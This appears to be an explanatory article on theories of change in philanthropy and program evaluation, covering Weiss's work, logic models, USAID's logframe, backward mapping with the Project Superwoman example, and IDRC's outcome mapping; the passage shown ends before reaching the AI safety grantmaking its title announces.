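# Theories of Change in Philanthropy and AI Safety Grantmaking

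## What a theory of change is and where the practice came from

A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why people expect an activity to lead to intermediate outcomes and, through them, to a long-term goal. It is usually a diagram of boxes and arrows with some pages of explanation. Charities, foundations and government departments write one when they plan a project, and evaluators later use it to check whether the project worked as its planners expected. The practice comes from program evaluation, the branch of social research concerned with whether social programs work, and the name caught on in the United States in the mid-1990s. Funders of work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted the practice.

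### The basic terms

Suppose a cycling charity wants fewer cycling injuries after dark. In November it buys 500 sets of bicycle lights and gives them away outside a railway station.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The money, staff and materials that go into a project | A small grant, two volunteers, 500 sets of lights |
| Activity | What the people in the project do | Handing out lights at the station |
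| Output | What the project produces | 500 cyclists with a new set of lights |
| Outcome | What changes as a result | More cyclists ride with lights on |
| Impact | The final change in the world that the planners seek | Fewer cycling injuries after dark |
| Causal link | The claim, shown as an arrow, that one step helps to bring about the next | Riding with lights on makes a collision less likely |
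| Assumption | A condition outside the project's activities that must hold for a causal link to work | Drivers hit cyclists at night mostly because they do not see them |
| Indicator | Something observable that shows whether a step has happened | The share of bicycles with lights on at one junction at 6 p.m. |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the project | Some of the 500 would have bought lights anyway |

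Most of the content of a theory of change is in the arrows and the assumptions behind them. It is easy to count the lights taken from the stand, but whether they prevent injuries depends on drivers, batteries and who takes the lights. The UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex*, a supplement to its evaluation handbook, recommends testing the most uncertain or risky assumptions first, because those pose the greatest threat to the outcomes.

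An indicator alone cannot show that the project caused a change. The share of bicycles with lights on may rise because the police have started to fine people, in which case it would have risen without the charity. Setting the steps out in order does help to find where a project is failing, though. BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, recommends looking for the place where the chain seems to break, where one intermediate outcome occurs but the next does not follow. If far more cyclists use lights but injuries stay level, the charity should question its assumption that lights reduce injuries before it changes the stand at the station.

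Usage outside this table is loose. Patricia Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, listed nine labels in use, including "program theory", "program logic" and "intervention theory", and found that evaluators did not distinguish between their meanings.

### Initiatives that nobody could evaluate

Starting in the late 1980s, American foundations funded a new kind of anti-poverty project, the comprehensive community initiative. These projects tried to improve a poor neighborhood's schools, health care, housing, social services and economy together, with residents in positions of authority. The Ford Foundation's Neighborhood and Family Initiative ran for ten years in four neighborhoods in four cities. Frusciante (2004) studied its eleven public evaluation reports.

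The foundations wanted to know whether their money was doing any good, and evaluators had no sound way to tell them. The standard way to estimate what would have happened without a program is to randomly assign people to the program or a comparison group, but nobody could do that with whole neighborhoods. Local statistics were a poor substitute. The evaluation scholar Carol Weiss pointed out in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that a neighborhood's crime or employment rate covers everyone who lives there, including the many people the initiative never reached, so the rate might not change even if the initiative was helping some residents. If it did change, the cause could be a factory closure or a new federal program. Nobody knew how many years to wait before expecting a change, either.

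In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, a paper from the late 1990s, James Connell and Anne Kubisch described three options for evaluators facing an initiative that was hard to evaluate. They could record what the initiative did and say little about its effects, evaluate it with methods that did not fit, or wait until it was more mature.

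Part of the trouble was that the initiatives' designs were vague. Participants readily agreed on distant goals such as higher graduation rates, because the goals were too broad for anyone to oppose, and they could say what they would do in the first months. Few could describe the steps in between. Connell and Kubisch report that when asked what an initiative would be doing in its fifth year, participants commonly replied, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

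The links that people did specify were often weak, including the early ones. In Connell and Kubisch's hypothetical plan for education reform, research supported the later step, that certain changes inside schools improve pupils' performance. There was much less evidence for the step before it, that a task force within the initiative would get schools to make those changes. Without a written chain of steps, an evaluator who found no improvement in test scores could not tell whether the task force had never got going, the schools had ignored it, or the new practices had not worked.

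### Weiss's argument of 1995

The Aspen Institute, an American policy organization, ran a Roundtable on these initiatives, and Weiss sat on its steering committee on evaluation. In her chapter for the Roundtable's 1995 book, she proposed that evaluators first draw out the "theories of change" behind an initiative in as much detail as they could, then collect data on each step to see which assumptions held and where the others broke down.

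Weiss's example is a job-training program for disadvantaged young people. Its sponsors assume that these young people are out of work because they lack skills and work habits, not because the local economy has no jobs for them. She lists fifteen smaller assumptions under this broad one. Young people have to hear of the program, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to teach well, and the trainees have to learn and then look for work. There have to be decent jobs in the trades they learned, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay. If nine in ten of the trainees who reached each step got past it, only about one in five would get through all fifteen.

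That fits the modest results of real programs. Weiss wrote that employment rose by 5 to 10 percent in the best cases. Policy circles had celebrated a San Diego program because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs. Part of that difference had faded by the five-year follow-up.

Weiss then read the community initiatives' program documents and identified seven assumptions that their designers seemed to share. One was that about half a million dollars a year per community would make a significant difference, although the War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent far more. Another was that services for poor families would succeed whatever the state of the job market. Designers also expected public agencies to coordinate their work at the neighborhood level, though every study Weiss knew of had found this extraordinarily hard to achieve. The evidence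 on most of the assumptions was inconclusive, and evaluators had hardly examined them until then.

Weiss expected several benefits from the exercise. Evaluators on small budgets could concentrate on the doubtful links and skip those that earlier research had settled. For example, evaluators of programs that help smokers quit only count the people who quit, since medical researchers have already shown that quitting improves health. Findings about an assumption common to many programs would add up over time, and might influence policy more than an evaluation of any single program. Staff would also discover where they disagreed. She imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection and whose supervisor wants children to earn approval by learning numbers and colors. The two may undo each other's work without knowing it.

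Weiss was more careful about proof. She argued that following the small steps makes it more plausible that a program, rather than outside events, produced the results, but she added that few people had yet tried this on a large scale and that big promises would be premature. Connell and Kubisch suggested that everyone involved agree in advance on which activities should lead to which outcomes, then credit the initiative if events roughly followed that course. They conceded that this is weaker evidence than random assignment. Agreeing in advance is valuable because it stops people from making up an explanation afterwards, but it does not show what would have happened without the initiative. Weiss also foresaw that people might state their theories too loosely for any data to count against them, unless they also wrote down what they were *not* assuming.

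### Delivery and mechanism

The idea was older than the 1995 chapter. Weiss traced its history in a 1997 chapter, and Rogers wrote a commentary on it ten years later. In 1967 Edward Suchman wrote that a program might fail either because its staff do not carry out the planned activities or because the activities, even when carried out, do not have the desired effect. Weiss's 1972 textbook, *Evaluation Research*, included a diagram of several ways that teachers' visits to pupils' homes might lead to better reading. Teachers might come to understand the family's culture and teach in ways that suited the child; parents might learn what the school expected and help with homework; or the visit might reveal a health problem that was holding the child back. She urged evaluators to collect data on every link in the diagram.

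From 1980, Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi developed this into what they called theory-driven evaluation. They added the requirement that the theory behind a program should come from social science rather than from premises that seemed reasonable to its staff.

In the 1997 chapter, Weiss sharpened Suchman's distinction. *Implementation theory* is the assumption that results should follow if staff deliver the program as planned, with enough quality and intensity. *Program theory* (she wrote "programmatic theory") concerns the mechanism, which is the participants' response to the activities. Her example is contraceptive counseling that is associated with fewer pregnancies. The counseling is the activity, and the mechanism could be the knowledge women gain, greater confidence in their relationships, or a weaker taboo against family planning. An evaluator who records only the number of sessions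 cannot tell these mechanisms apart.

A program can deliver what it planned and still fail because its mechanism doesn't work. Suppose the cycling charity gives away all 500 sets of lights on time, but nearly all of them go to commuters who already own lights and put the new ones in a drawer. The volunteers have carried out the plan, but almost nothing has changed on the road. Delivery can also fail before the mechanism is tested. If the supplier doesn't send the lights until April, when the evenings are bright, the charity doesn't learn whether its idea was right.

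*Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an evaluator's essay on the 1997 chapter, describes an odder case, in which staff deliver a program properly and get good results, but through a different mechanism from the one its designers believed in. The evaluator reports finding programs whose centerpiece did nothing, while participants benefited most from parts the designers had thought minor. This hardly matters while the program stays unchanged, but anyone who trims it or copies it elsewhere may cut the part that works.

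Evaluators mostly checked whether programs were delivered as planned, even when they said they were testing a theory. Weiss discusses a study of school lessons on healthy eating. The researchers measured how much of the course teachers taught and how much they changed it, and related this to what pupils knew about diet and what they intended to eat. Weiss admired the analysis. But the designers had expected the lessons to work by changing certain psychological and social factors in the pupils, and the researchers' published evaluation did not cover whether those factors had changed.

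### From evaluators to funders

Weiss wrote for evaluators, but foundations were involved from the start. They had paid for the community initiatives, and some of their influential members already doubted that standard evaluation suited such complex work. By her own account, she had expected the 1995 book to be obscure and was surprised when both evaluators and sponsors welcomed it warmly. She thought this was partly because the method seemed to offer a way to strengthen causal claims where random assignment was impossible.

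ActKnowledge, a social enterprise in New York, then worked with the Roundtable on training materials and a website. In 2010 Paul Brest, who then ran the Hewlett Foundation, defended the practice to other grantmakers. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* describes growth since 1995 as exponential among philanthropies, government agencies and international charities. The Center promotes the method and gives no figures, but Rogers, an evaluator, saw the same trend. She wrote that by 2007 many funders required a logic model or program theory in proposals. Aid agencies had already been requiring something similar, the logical framework, a planning matrix that dates from around 1971.

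As a result, project teams write theories of change to justify their work to funders as well as to plan it. The doubtful assumptions are the useful ones for planning. The cycling charity should write down that most commuters may already own lights, because if they do, its volunteers should go somewhere else. But in a grant application, the same sentence is a reason to reject the charity. Weiss noticed a similar problem before funders required the document, writing that initiatives expose themselves to attack when they state their assumptions openly, and that shrewd local leaders "do not always want to put all their cards on the table."

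The two uses also create a tension over timing. Planners want to revise the theory as they learn, while a funder needs it fixed enough to judge the odds of success. Connell and Kubisch left each initiative to balance these needs. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) describes a related tension in evaluation generally. It gives learning and accountability as the two main purposes of evaluation and says that balancing them can be difficult. These tensions don't always lead to conflict, because a funder can choose to reward applicants who point out the weak links in their theories, but applicants have to believe that the funder will do so.

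Rogers found that many organizations that claimed to use program theory had settled on a row of about five boxes, from inputs to impacts, with unlabeled arrows between them. She thought this was a good start for people who were used to thinking only about activities. The diagram let them check delivery, but it left out the mechanisms that Weiss had wanted evaluators to test.

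## Logic models and working backward from the goal

The row of five boxes that Rogers saw in so many organizations is a logic model, a diagram or table that runs from a project's inputs to its impact. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), a handbook for the foundation's staff and grantees, divides the row into two parts. The first two boxes, resources (another name for inputs) and activities, are the planned work, and the other three are the intended results. In the guide, outcomes are changes in participants, such as in their behavior or skills, and impact is a change in organizations, communities or systems. The guide places short-term outcomes at one to three years, longer-term outcomes at four to six, and impact at seven to ten, which is often after the grant has ended.

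People read the diagram from left to right and turn each arrow into an "if ... then" sentence. If the program has its resources, its staff can carry out the activities. If they do, they "will hopefully" deliver the intended services, and if they deliver those, the participants "will benefit in certain ways." The word "hopefully" is oddly placed, because it qualifies the delivery of services, which is largely up to the staff, but not the link between services and benefits, which Weiss wanted evaluators to test.

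The guide's first example is a family's holiday trip from South Carolina to Iowa. The resources include flight schedules and frequent flyer miles, the activities include buying tickets, and the output is a ticket for everyone. The outcome is that the family enjoys the vacation, and the impact is continued good relations with the relatives. The model works well as a checklist, since the family will notice if nobody has arranged a ride to the airport, but it doesn't explain why having tickets would lead the family to enjoy the visit.

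### The logframe and its test

The logical framework, or logframe, is an older tool with columns for evidence and assumptions. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) asked consultants to study how it evaluated its projects. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), the consultants' manual, lists three problems they found. Objectives were too vague for evaluators to compare the plan with what had happened. Managers justified their projects by their expected benefits, but did not want to be held responsible for those benefits because too much lay outside their control. Without agreed targets, evaluators used their own ideas of what was good, and people argued about the results instead of improving the project.

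The consultants' answer drew on the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. USAID tested it in 1970 and had introduced it in thirty country programs by the end of 1971. In 1975, Canada's aid agency decided to use it worldwide. USAID's *The Logical Framework* (2012) lists the World Bank and the British, Australian and Swedish aid agencies among its other users. The University of Wisconsin System's *Developing a Logic Model* (2008), a teaching guide, treats the logframe as a precedent for today's logic models.

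A logframe has four levels of objectives, which planners read from the bottom up. The purpose is roughly what a logic model calls an outcome, and the goal is the impact. The table gives a shortened version of the manual's main example, a rice project with money in Thai baht and land in rai (seven rai is a little over a hectare).

| Level | Objective | Indicator | Means of verification | Assumptions |
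|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Small farmers earn more | Their yearly income rises from 70 to 110 baht between 1976 and 1978 | Sales, price and tax figures | Inflation stays at or below 12 percent a year |
| Purpose | Small farmers grow more rice | 30,000 farmers with seven rai or less raise their yields by 50 percent in two years | Harvest records and surveys | The market absorbs the extra rice, and the price holds up |
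| Outputs | Trained farmers, a credit system, and a supply of seed and fertilizer | 35,000 trained farmers by December 1978, 98 percent of whom use the new techniques properly | Project records and spot checks | Ten inches of rain fall between May and October |
| Inputs | Recruiting and teaching farmers, building stores, hiring a credit specialist | Staff time and money spent | The manager's records | Farmers are willing to accept new methods |

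The indicators, in the second column, should state a quantity, a quality and a date. "Production increases" would be true if one farmer grew 2 percent more. The full indicator for the rice project also requires the new rice to be at least as good as the old, because a larger harvest of poor rice would count as a failure. An indicator has to be independent of the level below. A new health center with doctors and medicines is an output, and it does not show that anyone has received care. To show that, planners need an indicator such as the number of children vaccinated.

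To fill in the third column, planners have to find out early whether the evidence exists. In one of the manual's examples, the planners of a housing project wanted to check where buyers had lived before, but found that the land office kept no such records. They had to get the information another way, such as by visiting the new owners.

At every level, the planned results and the assumptions beside them in the last column must together be enough to produce the results at the level above. Catching the eight o'clock bus gets a commuter to the office on time only if the bus does not break down and the traffic keeps moving. In the rice project, trained farmers, seed, fertilizer and credit, plus enough rain, should produce the larger harvest. That harvest, plus a market that can absorb it at a decent price, should raise incomes.

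The targets at each level also have to be consistent with each other. If 98 percent of the 35,000 trained farmers use the new techniques properly, that makes 34,300. The purpose calls for 30,000 farmers with higher yields, so the project could still achieve it if 4,300 of those farmers had a bad harvest. At the top level, Practical Concepts Incorporated treats a project as necessary for the goal but not sufficient, so planners have to include among their assumptions the other projects that the goal depends on.

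The test is too easy to pass on its own, because a planner can make any level sufficient by adding enough assumptions. So planners also have to judge how likely each assumption is to hold. Suppose the rice needs steady rain from May to October, and the records show that June and July were too dry in eight of the last twenty years. The planners can add irrigation, find another project to build it, lower the target or drop the project. They may have to make a vague assumption more specific before they can judge it. "Equipment available on time" might depend on whether the dockworkers strike, which might depend on whether the government signs their contract by June 28. A manager can follow those negotiations and change the schedule if they go badly.

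A logframe gives managers a reason to write down their doubts. Managers are responsible for producing the outputs but not for achieving the purpose, and the superiors who approve the plan also accept its assumptions. If a plan assumes enough rain and the rain fails, the manager does not take the blame alone, a protection that grant applicants do not have.

Critics later complained that logframes were too rigid and linear, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The manual's form is linear, since it has four levels and every link runs upward, but its instructions are flexible. They tell planners to expect many changes on paper and to keep checking the assumptions once the project starts.

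### One literacy program, drawn three times

Even with an assumptions column, planners can leave out why a link should work. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) funds evaluations of development programs and asks applicants for a theory of change. A post on its website uses three diagrams of the same adult literacy program to explain what many theories of change lack.

The first drawing has only boxes and arrows. The program offers training, adults attend, they learn to read, they get better jobs and they earn more. An evaluator can use the drawing to decide what to measure and in what order. If the adults learn to read but earn no more than before, the evaluator knows that the program failed at a step after reading, but not why.

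The second drawing adds the assumptions behind the arrows: adults will seek the training, the training will teach them to read, and people who can read will find better-paid work. This gives the planners a list of things to worry about. But each assumption almost repeats its arrow. Assuming that training leads to literacy just means assuming that the arrow from training to literacy works. 3ie compares this to the theory that good things must cause good things.

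The third drawing bases each arrow on a theory, meaning a general explanation that observation and experiment have repeatedly confirmed. The first arrow relies on a theory from economics. Adults will choose the training if it makes them better off in their present circumstances, so planners need to know those circumstances. Few adults may enroll in a course that conflicts with paid work, even if they would all like to read. The second arrow relies on a theory of how adults learn to read, which affects how to teach the lessons. The third relies on a theory of the local labor market, in which employers must be short of literate workers for jobs that pay more. This theory also raises a possibility that the first two drawings do not. If the program succeeds with many people, the new supply of literate workers may push their wages down.

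A theory can change a program's design before the program runs. The post's author was helping to evaluate a television soap opera about violent extremism, which was supposed to make viewers dislike the bad characters and change their behavior. The evaluators looked for a reason to expect this, but the theory they found, social learning theory, predicts that people copy the behavior they see on screen, good or bad, even if the plot punishes the bad. The theory favors stories that mostly show behavior worth copying, so the evaluators suggested changes to the script.

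An assumption backed by good research serves much of the same purpose as a theory, so the line between the two is less firm than 3ie suggests when it insists that assumptions are not theory. A theory has the advantage of covering more than one program, so evidence from elsewhere bears on it, but someone has to choose the theory. One program may need theories from several disciplines, as with the farmer field schools that the post also discusses, and planners may pick the ones that suit them.

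### Starting from the goal

The literacy program began with an activity somebody already had in mind. In backward mapping, planners instead start with the goal and work out at each step what must already be in place. Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, the Aspen Roundtable's guide for people who run planning meetings, divides the work into five tasks. *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (Taplin, Clark and colleagues, 2013) describes ActKnowledge's version of the procedure, which is much the same.

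The group first agrees on a long-term outcome specific enough that people can work out what it requires and tell when it has happened. "Improved family functioning" is too vague. Taplin and colleagues also draw a dashed line, the "accountability ceiling", above the last outcome the organization takes responsibility for. For example, a job-training charity may aim to reduce poverty in its neighborhood. Less poverty goes above the line, as the impact, and an outcome the charity can realistically achieve goes below it.

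Next the group asks what must exist before that outcome can exist, and participants write their answers on sticky notes. Anderson bans verbs at this stage because people tend to jump to what they want to do. A note can describe a state, such as "healthy children", but not an activity, such as "vaccinate children". Participants also imagine they have unlimited power and resources, so they do not leave out a condition just because they cannot achieve it. They choose the four to six most important preconditions, place them in a row under the goal, and ask the same question about each. After three or four rows, they usually reach changes they can start working on now.

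The third task is to choose an indicator for every precondition. The group decides whose change counts, how much those people have to change (the threshold) and by when (the timeline), and a researcher later measures their starting point (the baseline). In an example from Taplin and colleagues, 80 percent of fourth graders will read at grade level by the end of a program's second year. Timelines matter for every precondition on the map, because a slow early step delays everything above it. Anderson reports two common mistakes. Some groups pick whatever data they already have, such as test scores for a youth program that wasn't meant to raise them. Others measure a cause of the precondition instead of evidence that it has been met. For example, if the precondition is that all five-year-olds are healthy, the number of days children miss because of illness is a better indicator than vaccinations,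 which come earlier in the chain.

The group plans activities, which the guide calls interventions, only after it has mapped the outcomes. For each outcome, the group decides whether it is beyond their influence, will follow from an earlier outcome without further help, or needs an intervention. Anderson warns against the natural hope that one large program at the start will bring about all the later outcomes.

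The last task is to write down the assumptions and question them. In one neighborhood plan, the outcome was better-looking streets, and the precondition was that all properties meet city and state rules. The planners intended to send out the rules, hold workshops and find experts to help with a beautification program. Sending out the rules makes sense if the owners do not know them. But landlords who know the rules and ignore them may need the threat of a fine, and sending out the rules does not help homeowners who cannot afford the repairs.

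Some assumptions belong on the map itself. Taplin and colleagues advise a job-training program to add "jobs are available" as a precondition unless it can safely assume that there will be work for its trainees. Somebody then has to check whether the precondition holds.

Finally, the group asks whether the plan is plausible, feasible and testable. It is plausible if the steps make sense as a way to reach the goal, feasible if the organization has the people and money for it, and testable if the indicators are clear enough for an evaluator to use. Taplin and colleagues suggest explaining each connection aloud and noticing where the speaker stumbles. This catches gaps, but a fluent explanation can still be false, and the people judging it are mostly those who wrote it. Anderson warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and recommends research before and during the process, which usually takes about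 six months.

### Project Superwoman

The guide's worked example is Project Superwoman, which Heléne Clark of ActKnowledge adapted from a real program. In it, a social service agency, a job-training center and a women's shelter share the goal of long-term employment at a livable wage for survivors of domestic violence. They choose electrical work, plumbing, carpentry and building maintenance because these trades pay more than the minimum wage and offer a chance of promotion and, in some jobs, union membership.

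Three preconditions lead directly to the goal. The women have coping skills, they have marketable skills in these trades, and they behave as employers expect. The planners then ask what each of these requires. To cope, the women need to know how to get help and deal with their problems, which requires counseling and a new support system. To learn a trade, they have to attend training. To learn how to behave at work, they have to attend classes on what employers expect and do internships, which work only if employers know how to use interns. All of this depends on the women enrolling. Before they enroll, they have to hear about the program, have regular child care and be ready to commit.

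Fourteen interventions accompany this map, including an outreach campaign, screening, counseling, help with short-term crises such as evictions, courses, a database of employers and help in finding permanent jobs. The planners also list seven assumptions, including that jobs exist in these trades and that survivors need to be emotionally ready for work. The second assumption explains why the program offers counseling as well as courses. A training center that had started from its own activities might have planned only the courses.

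The example also has gaps by the method's own standards. The map requires regular child care, but none of the fourteen interventions provides it. Perhaps the partners expect the women to arrange it themselves, or intend to admit only those who have it. The sample indicator for the goal is that 90 percent of graduates stay in a job for at least six months and earn at least $12 an hour. It has no deadline, though Anderson tells groups to set one.

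The indicator also compares two different groups of women. The baseline, with 47 percent unemployed and 53 percent on the minimum wage, covers all the women who attend the program, while the threshold covers only those who graduate. If the women with the worst prospects drop out, the result looks better even though the program has done nothing for them.

### When every precondition is right

Suppose that all the women in Project Superwoman learn to cope, learn a trade and behave well at work, and that local firms have vacancies. The women still won't reach the goal if the firms' owners refuse to hire women as electricians. The project description mentions the assumption that the partners can find employers who will hire them. But employers' willingness to hire women is not a box on the map, so it has no indicator. The partners might not discover the refusal until the first graduates apply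 for permanent jobs.

A condition is *necessary* for a goal if the goal cannot happen without it. A set of conditions is *sufficient* if the goal will happen whenever they all hold. A list of necessary conditions may not be sufficient, even if every item on it is correct. Suppose the cycling charity wants a commuter to ride home with lights on. The commuter must have lights, attach them to the bicycle, and have charged batteries. But a commuter who meets all three conditions on the charity's map may still leave the lights off because the street lamps are bright.

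Anderson wants every precondition to be necessary and the whole set to be sufficient, and Taplin and colleagues tell groups to ask about sufficiency directly. But the basic question in backward mapping is what must come first, so the answers are necessary conditions. Sufficiency is also harder to check, because people have to think of something missing from the list, whereas they can test whether a listed precondition is necessary by trying to imagine success without it. One way to check sufficiency is to suppose that every precondition has been met and the goal has still not been reached, then ask what went wrong.

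The need for a readable diagram makes this worse. If an outcome has eight requirements and the group keeps only the six most important, those six are not sufficient to produce the outcome. Anderson permits longer lists for complex initiatives and tells groups not to cut anything the explanation needs. But a tired group with little wall space may still treat the limit as strict. Taplin and colleagues describe "narrow" maps that leave out conditions the organization cannot influence. A narrow map for a job program might show the skills people need and omit child care. This is reasonable for a short summary, as long as nobody uses it to predict success.

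In practice, the conditions on the map are "sufficient" if they make the next step likely, not certain. Practical Concepts Incorporated says that planners never have a 100 percent chance that the outputs will achieve the purpose. People may disagree about how likely is enough. A longer chain needs more reliable steps, since each one adds another chance of failure.

Backward mapping can also lead to mistakes about what is necessary. If the charity wants fewer cycling injuries after dark, it may list "cyclists have lights" as a precondition. But a separate cycle path that the city keeps in good repair could reduce injuries even among cyclists without lights. Lights are necessary for an approach that combines them with attentive drivers, but not for the goal itself. A group that already has that approach in mind will give sensible answers about what it requires, and may never consider the path.

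Taplin and colleagues accept that there may be many routes to a goal. They suggest that a funder can map the main preconditions broadly and let its grantees try different ways of achieving them. A small charity cannot try everything, but it can ask whether anyone has reached the goal without a particular precondition. If another city has cut injuries with cycle paths, lights are one of several options, and the charity can compare their costs.

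Once a project is running, good indicators can help show what its map is missing. Taplin and colleagues write that a project can miss a target because of poor delivery, false assumptions, or a precondition left out of the theory. If the charity finds that its commuters have bicycle lights and charged batteries but still ride with the lights off, poor delivery is unlikely to be the reason, and the charity should ask the commuters why.

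Success is harder to interpret. According to Taplin and colleagues, a project's success gives its theory predictive power and makes the theory useful to others who want to repeat the project. Practical Concepts Incorporated was more careful, and an appendix to its manual describes a project that achieves its purpose after producing its two planned outputs. The evaluator then finds seven other causes that the planners had not foreseen and without which the project would have failed. Another team could produce the same two outputs and still fail because it would not know about the seven other causes.

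### Forward and backward together

Planners who work forward from an activity tend to miss alternatives to it. Taplin and colleagues describe a grantee that wants more media coverage of children without health insurance, so that the public becomes aware of the problem, so that policymakers take an interest, so that policies change, so that more children have insurance. The chain leaves out the parents, even though each step sounds reasonable. A planner who started from the goal of insured children would soon see that someone has to enroll them. If many of these children already qualify for coverage, helping their parents with the forms might do more good than a media campaign.

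Working backward has a different weakness, because the group asks only what would cause the outcome it wants and not what else its activities would cause. In the literacy example, the risk of falling wages becomes clear when someone considers what happens after many newly literate workers enter the labor market. A logic model does not guarantee that anyone will do this, because its last three columns are for intended results, though the W.K. Kellogg Foundation also counts unintended changes as impact.

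People who work backward also discover late how little of the map they can affect. They spend hours imagining they have unlimited power, then have to mark the few boxes they can act on. Anderson calls this part of the process "expectation management". It may be painful, but it is useful if the group then looks for partners or chooses a smaller goal. A group that starts from its own staff and budget is less likely to forget those limits, but it may never learn what the goal would require.

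Working forward from the outputs and asking what would happen next is a good way to check for sufficiency. The logframe's designers made this check part of their procedure, after a first pass that works down from the goal. In the rice project, planners first estimate how much a farmer has to earn for the work to be worthwhile, then how much rice the farmer must sell and at what price, and eventually what the project will cost. They then work back up with the money they really have, asking at each level whether the results and assumptions are enough to reach the next. A logframe therefore starts with backward mapping, even though people read the finished form from the bottom up. Someone who fills in the form only once, starting with the activities, skips the backward mapping.

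Both passes depend on what the participants know. If none of them has dealt with a builder who won't hire women, they may leave that problem out whichever end they start from. Anderson recommends inviting clients and researchers as well as staff, which should help. Anderson also recommends inviting funders, but staff may be less willing to point out a weak link in front of the people who pay for the project.

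## Outcome mapping and the limits of a project's influence

Project Superwoman depended on employers, whom its partners could persuade but not command. Organizations that fund research have a harder version of this problem, because many years may pass, and many other people may act, before a finding improves anyone's life. In 2001, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), one such funder, published a planning method for these cases called outcome mapping. Its users track changes in the behavior of those they work with directly, and do not judge a project by its final effects.

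*Outcome Mapping*, the method's original manual by Earl, Carden and Smutylo, explains why IDRC wanted the method. Aid budgets were shrinking, and donors increasingly asked for proof that a program had brought lasting improvements to large numbers of people. To prove this, a program had to isolate the causes of an improvement and credit them to one agency. IDRC had long struggled to do so because its research improved lives through "long, busy, discontinuous pathways", and tracing the connections was unreliable at best.

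They also thought that the demand for proof did harm. Staff who have to demonstrate their own program's effect have little reason to study what others contributed, and if they need results before the grant ends, they will choose safe goals they can reach quickly. Asking an outside agency to take credit is also paradoxical. The agency controls the budget, the design and the choice of partners at the start, but if the work goes well, local people gradually take over, so the agency has the least influence when the benefits appear.

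IDRC adapted outcome mapping from Outcome Engineering, which Barry Kibel of the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation had developed for American social services. Kibel's clients treated individuals, but IDRC needed a method for groups, organizations and networks, so it developed one with a foundation in Senegal and projects in India and Canada.

### From the vision to the progress markers

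The group plans the program in a workshop of about three days. It first writes a *vision*, which describes the world it would like to help bring about. The vision should go beyond what the program could achieve, and evaluators do not assess whether it came true. The group then writes a *mission*, which describes how the program will support the vision and in which areas it will work.

The group then names its *boundary partners*, the people and organizations it deals with directly and can hope to influence. As an outsider, the program can offer them money, ideas or training for a while, but they decide what to do. Earl and colleagues give the example of a rural charity that cannot influence the finance minister but can influence farmers' organizations, which can lobby the ministry. The charity's boundary partners are the farmers' organizations, not the minister. Other donors usually go on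 a separate list of "strategic partners", because the program needs their help but isn't trying to change them.

For each boundary partner, the group writes an *outcome challenge*, a description of how that partner would behave if the program were extremely successful. It usually has no percentages or deadline, since these might push people toward whatever is easiest to achieve and count. For example, some programs promote model forests, where communities, companies and officials plan the use of a forest together. Such a program might hope that local communities will take part in the planning, earn the trust of the other forest users, and call in outside experts when they need them.

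The outcome challenge is an ideal, so the group breaks it down into as many as fifteen *progress markers*, which are observable changes in behavior. The markers have three grades: the program expects to see the communities attend meetings of the forest partnership, would like to see them raise money from several sources, and would love to see them influence national policy. If partners quickly reach the "love to see" markers, the group set them too low. When somebody proposes a marker that would be hard to observe, the facilitator asks what a visitor would see.

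This focus on behavior applies even when the goal is a physical change, such as cleaner water. An evaluator would normally count the new filters and test the water before and after. Earl and colleagues point out that the water will not stay clean unless people look after it, so they would ask whether those responsible check for contaminants, change the filters and get expert help when necessary.

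The group plans its own work only at this stage. For each outcome challenge, it fills in a *strategy map* with three kinds of strategy. Causal strategies produce something directly, such as a report; persuasive ones include training; and supportive ones include regular help from a mentor. The group can direct each kind at the partner or at the partner's surroundings, for example by changing a rule or building a network. The program has the most control over the results of causal strategies. Finally, the group decides how to keep its organization effective, with practices such as seeking frank opinions from outsiders and checking on people it helped in the past.

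### Journals and evaluation

Once the program is running, the team meets every two or three months to fill in its journals. People forget details if the meetings are further apart, and the slow pace of change discourages them if the meetings are closer together. In the *outcome journal*, the team rates each partner's progress on the markers as low, medium or high, and notes the evidence, the other people and events that contributed, and any unexpected changes. The *strategy journal* covers what the program did and how well it worked, and the *performance journal* covers the team's own practices. If a partner isn't changing, the team asks whether it chose the wrong markers or the wrong strategy.

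Staff who write their own journals may hide failures. Earl and colleagues answer that, in IDRC's experience, staff are often harder on themselves than an outside evaluator would be. That is believable when the journals are for the team's own use, but less reassuring if a donor will read them before deciding whether to renew a grant.

The last step is to plan an in-depth evaluation of one issue, because no program can study everything in depth. The group decides who will use the findings, when they need them and what questions to ask. It can also rehearse with made-up good, bad and neutral findings. If none of them would change what the program does, the group is probably asking the wrong questions.

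Some organizations apply only parts of the method, according to *Outcome Mapping* (2024), a guide from INTRAC, a British training organization for charities.

### Control, influence and interest

Later guides describe a project's reach as three spheres. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome Mapping* defines the sphere of control as what a project can control directly, such as its resources and activities, and the sphere of influence as what it can influence but not control. The sphere of interest lies beyond these and contains the project's higher aims. *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research* presents the three as concentric circles, with the project's influence declining toward the outside. The cycling charity controls whether it hands out lights at the station, and it can influence whether commuters use them. The number of injuries is in its sphere of interest,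 because injuries also depend on drivers, the weather and the state of the roads.

The spheres help explain why users of outcome mapping speak of contribution instead of attribution. Attribution means crediting a change to one project alone, while contribution means the project was one of its causes. Suppose more commuters ride with lights after the charity's giveaway, a police campaign and a story in the local newspaper. The charity could not honestly claim the whole increase, but it might claim to have contributed.

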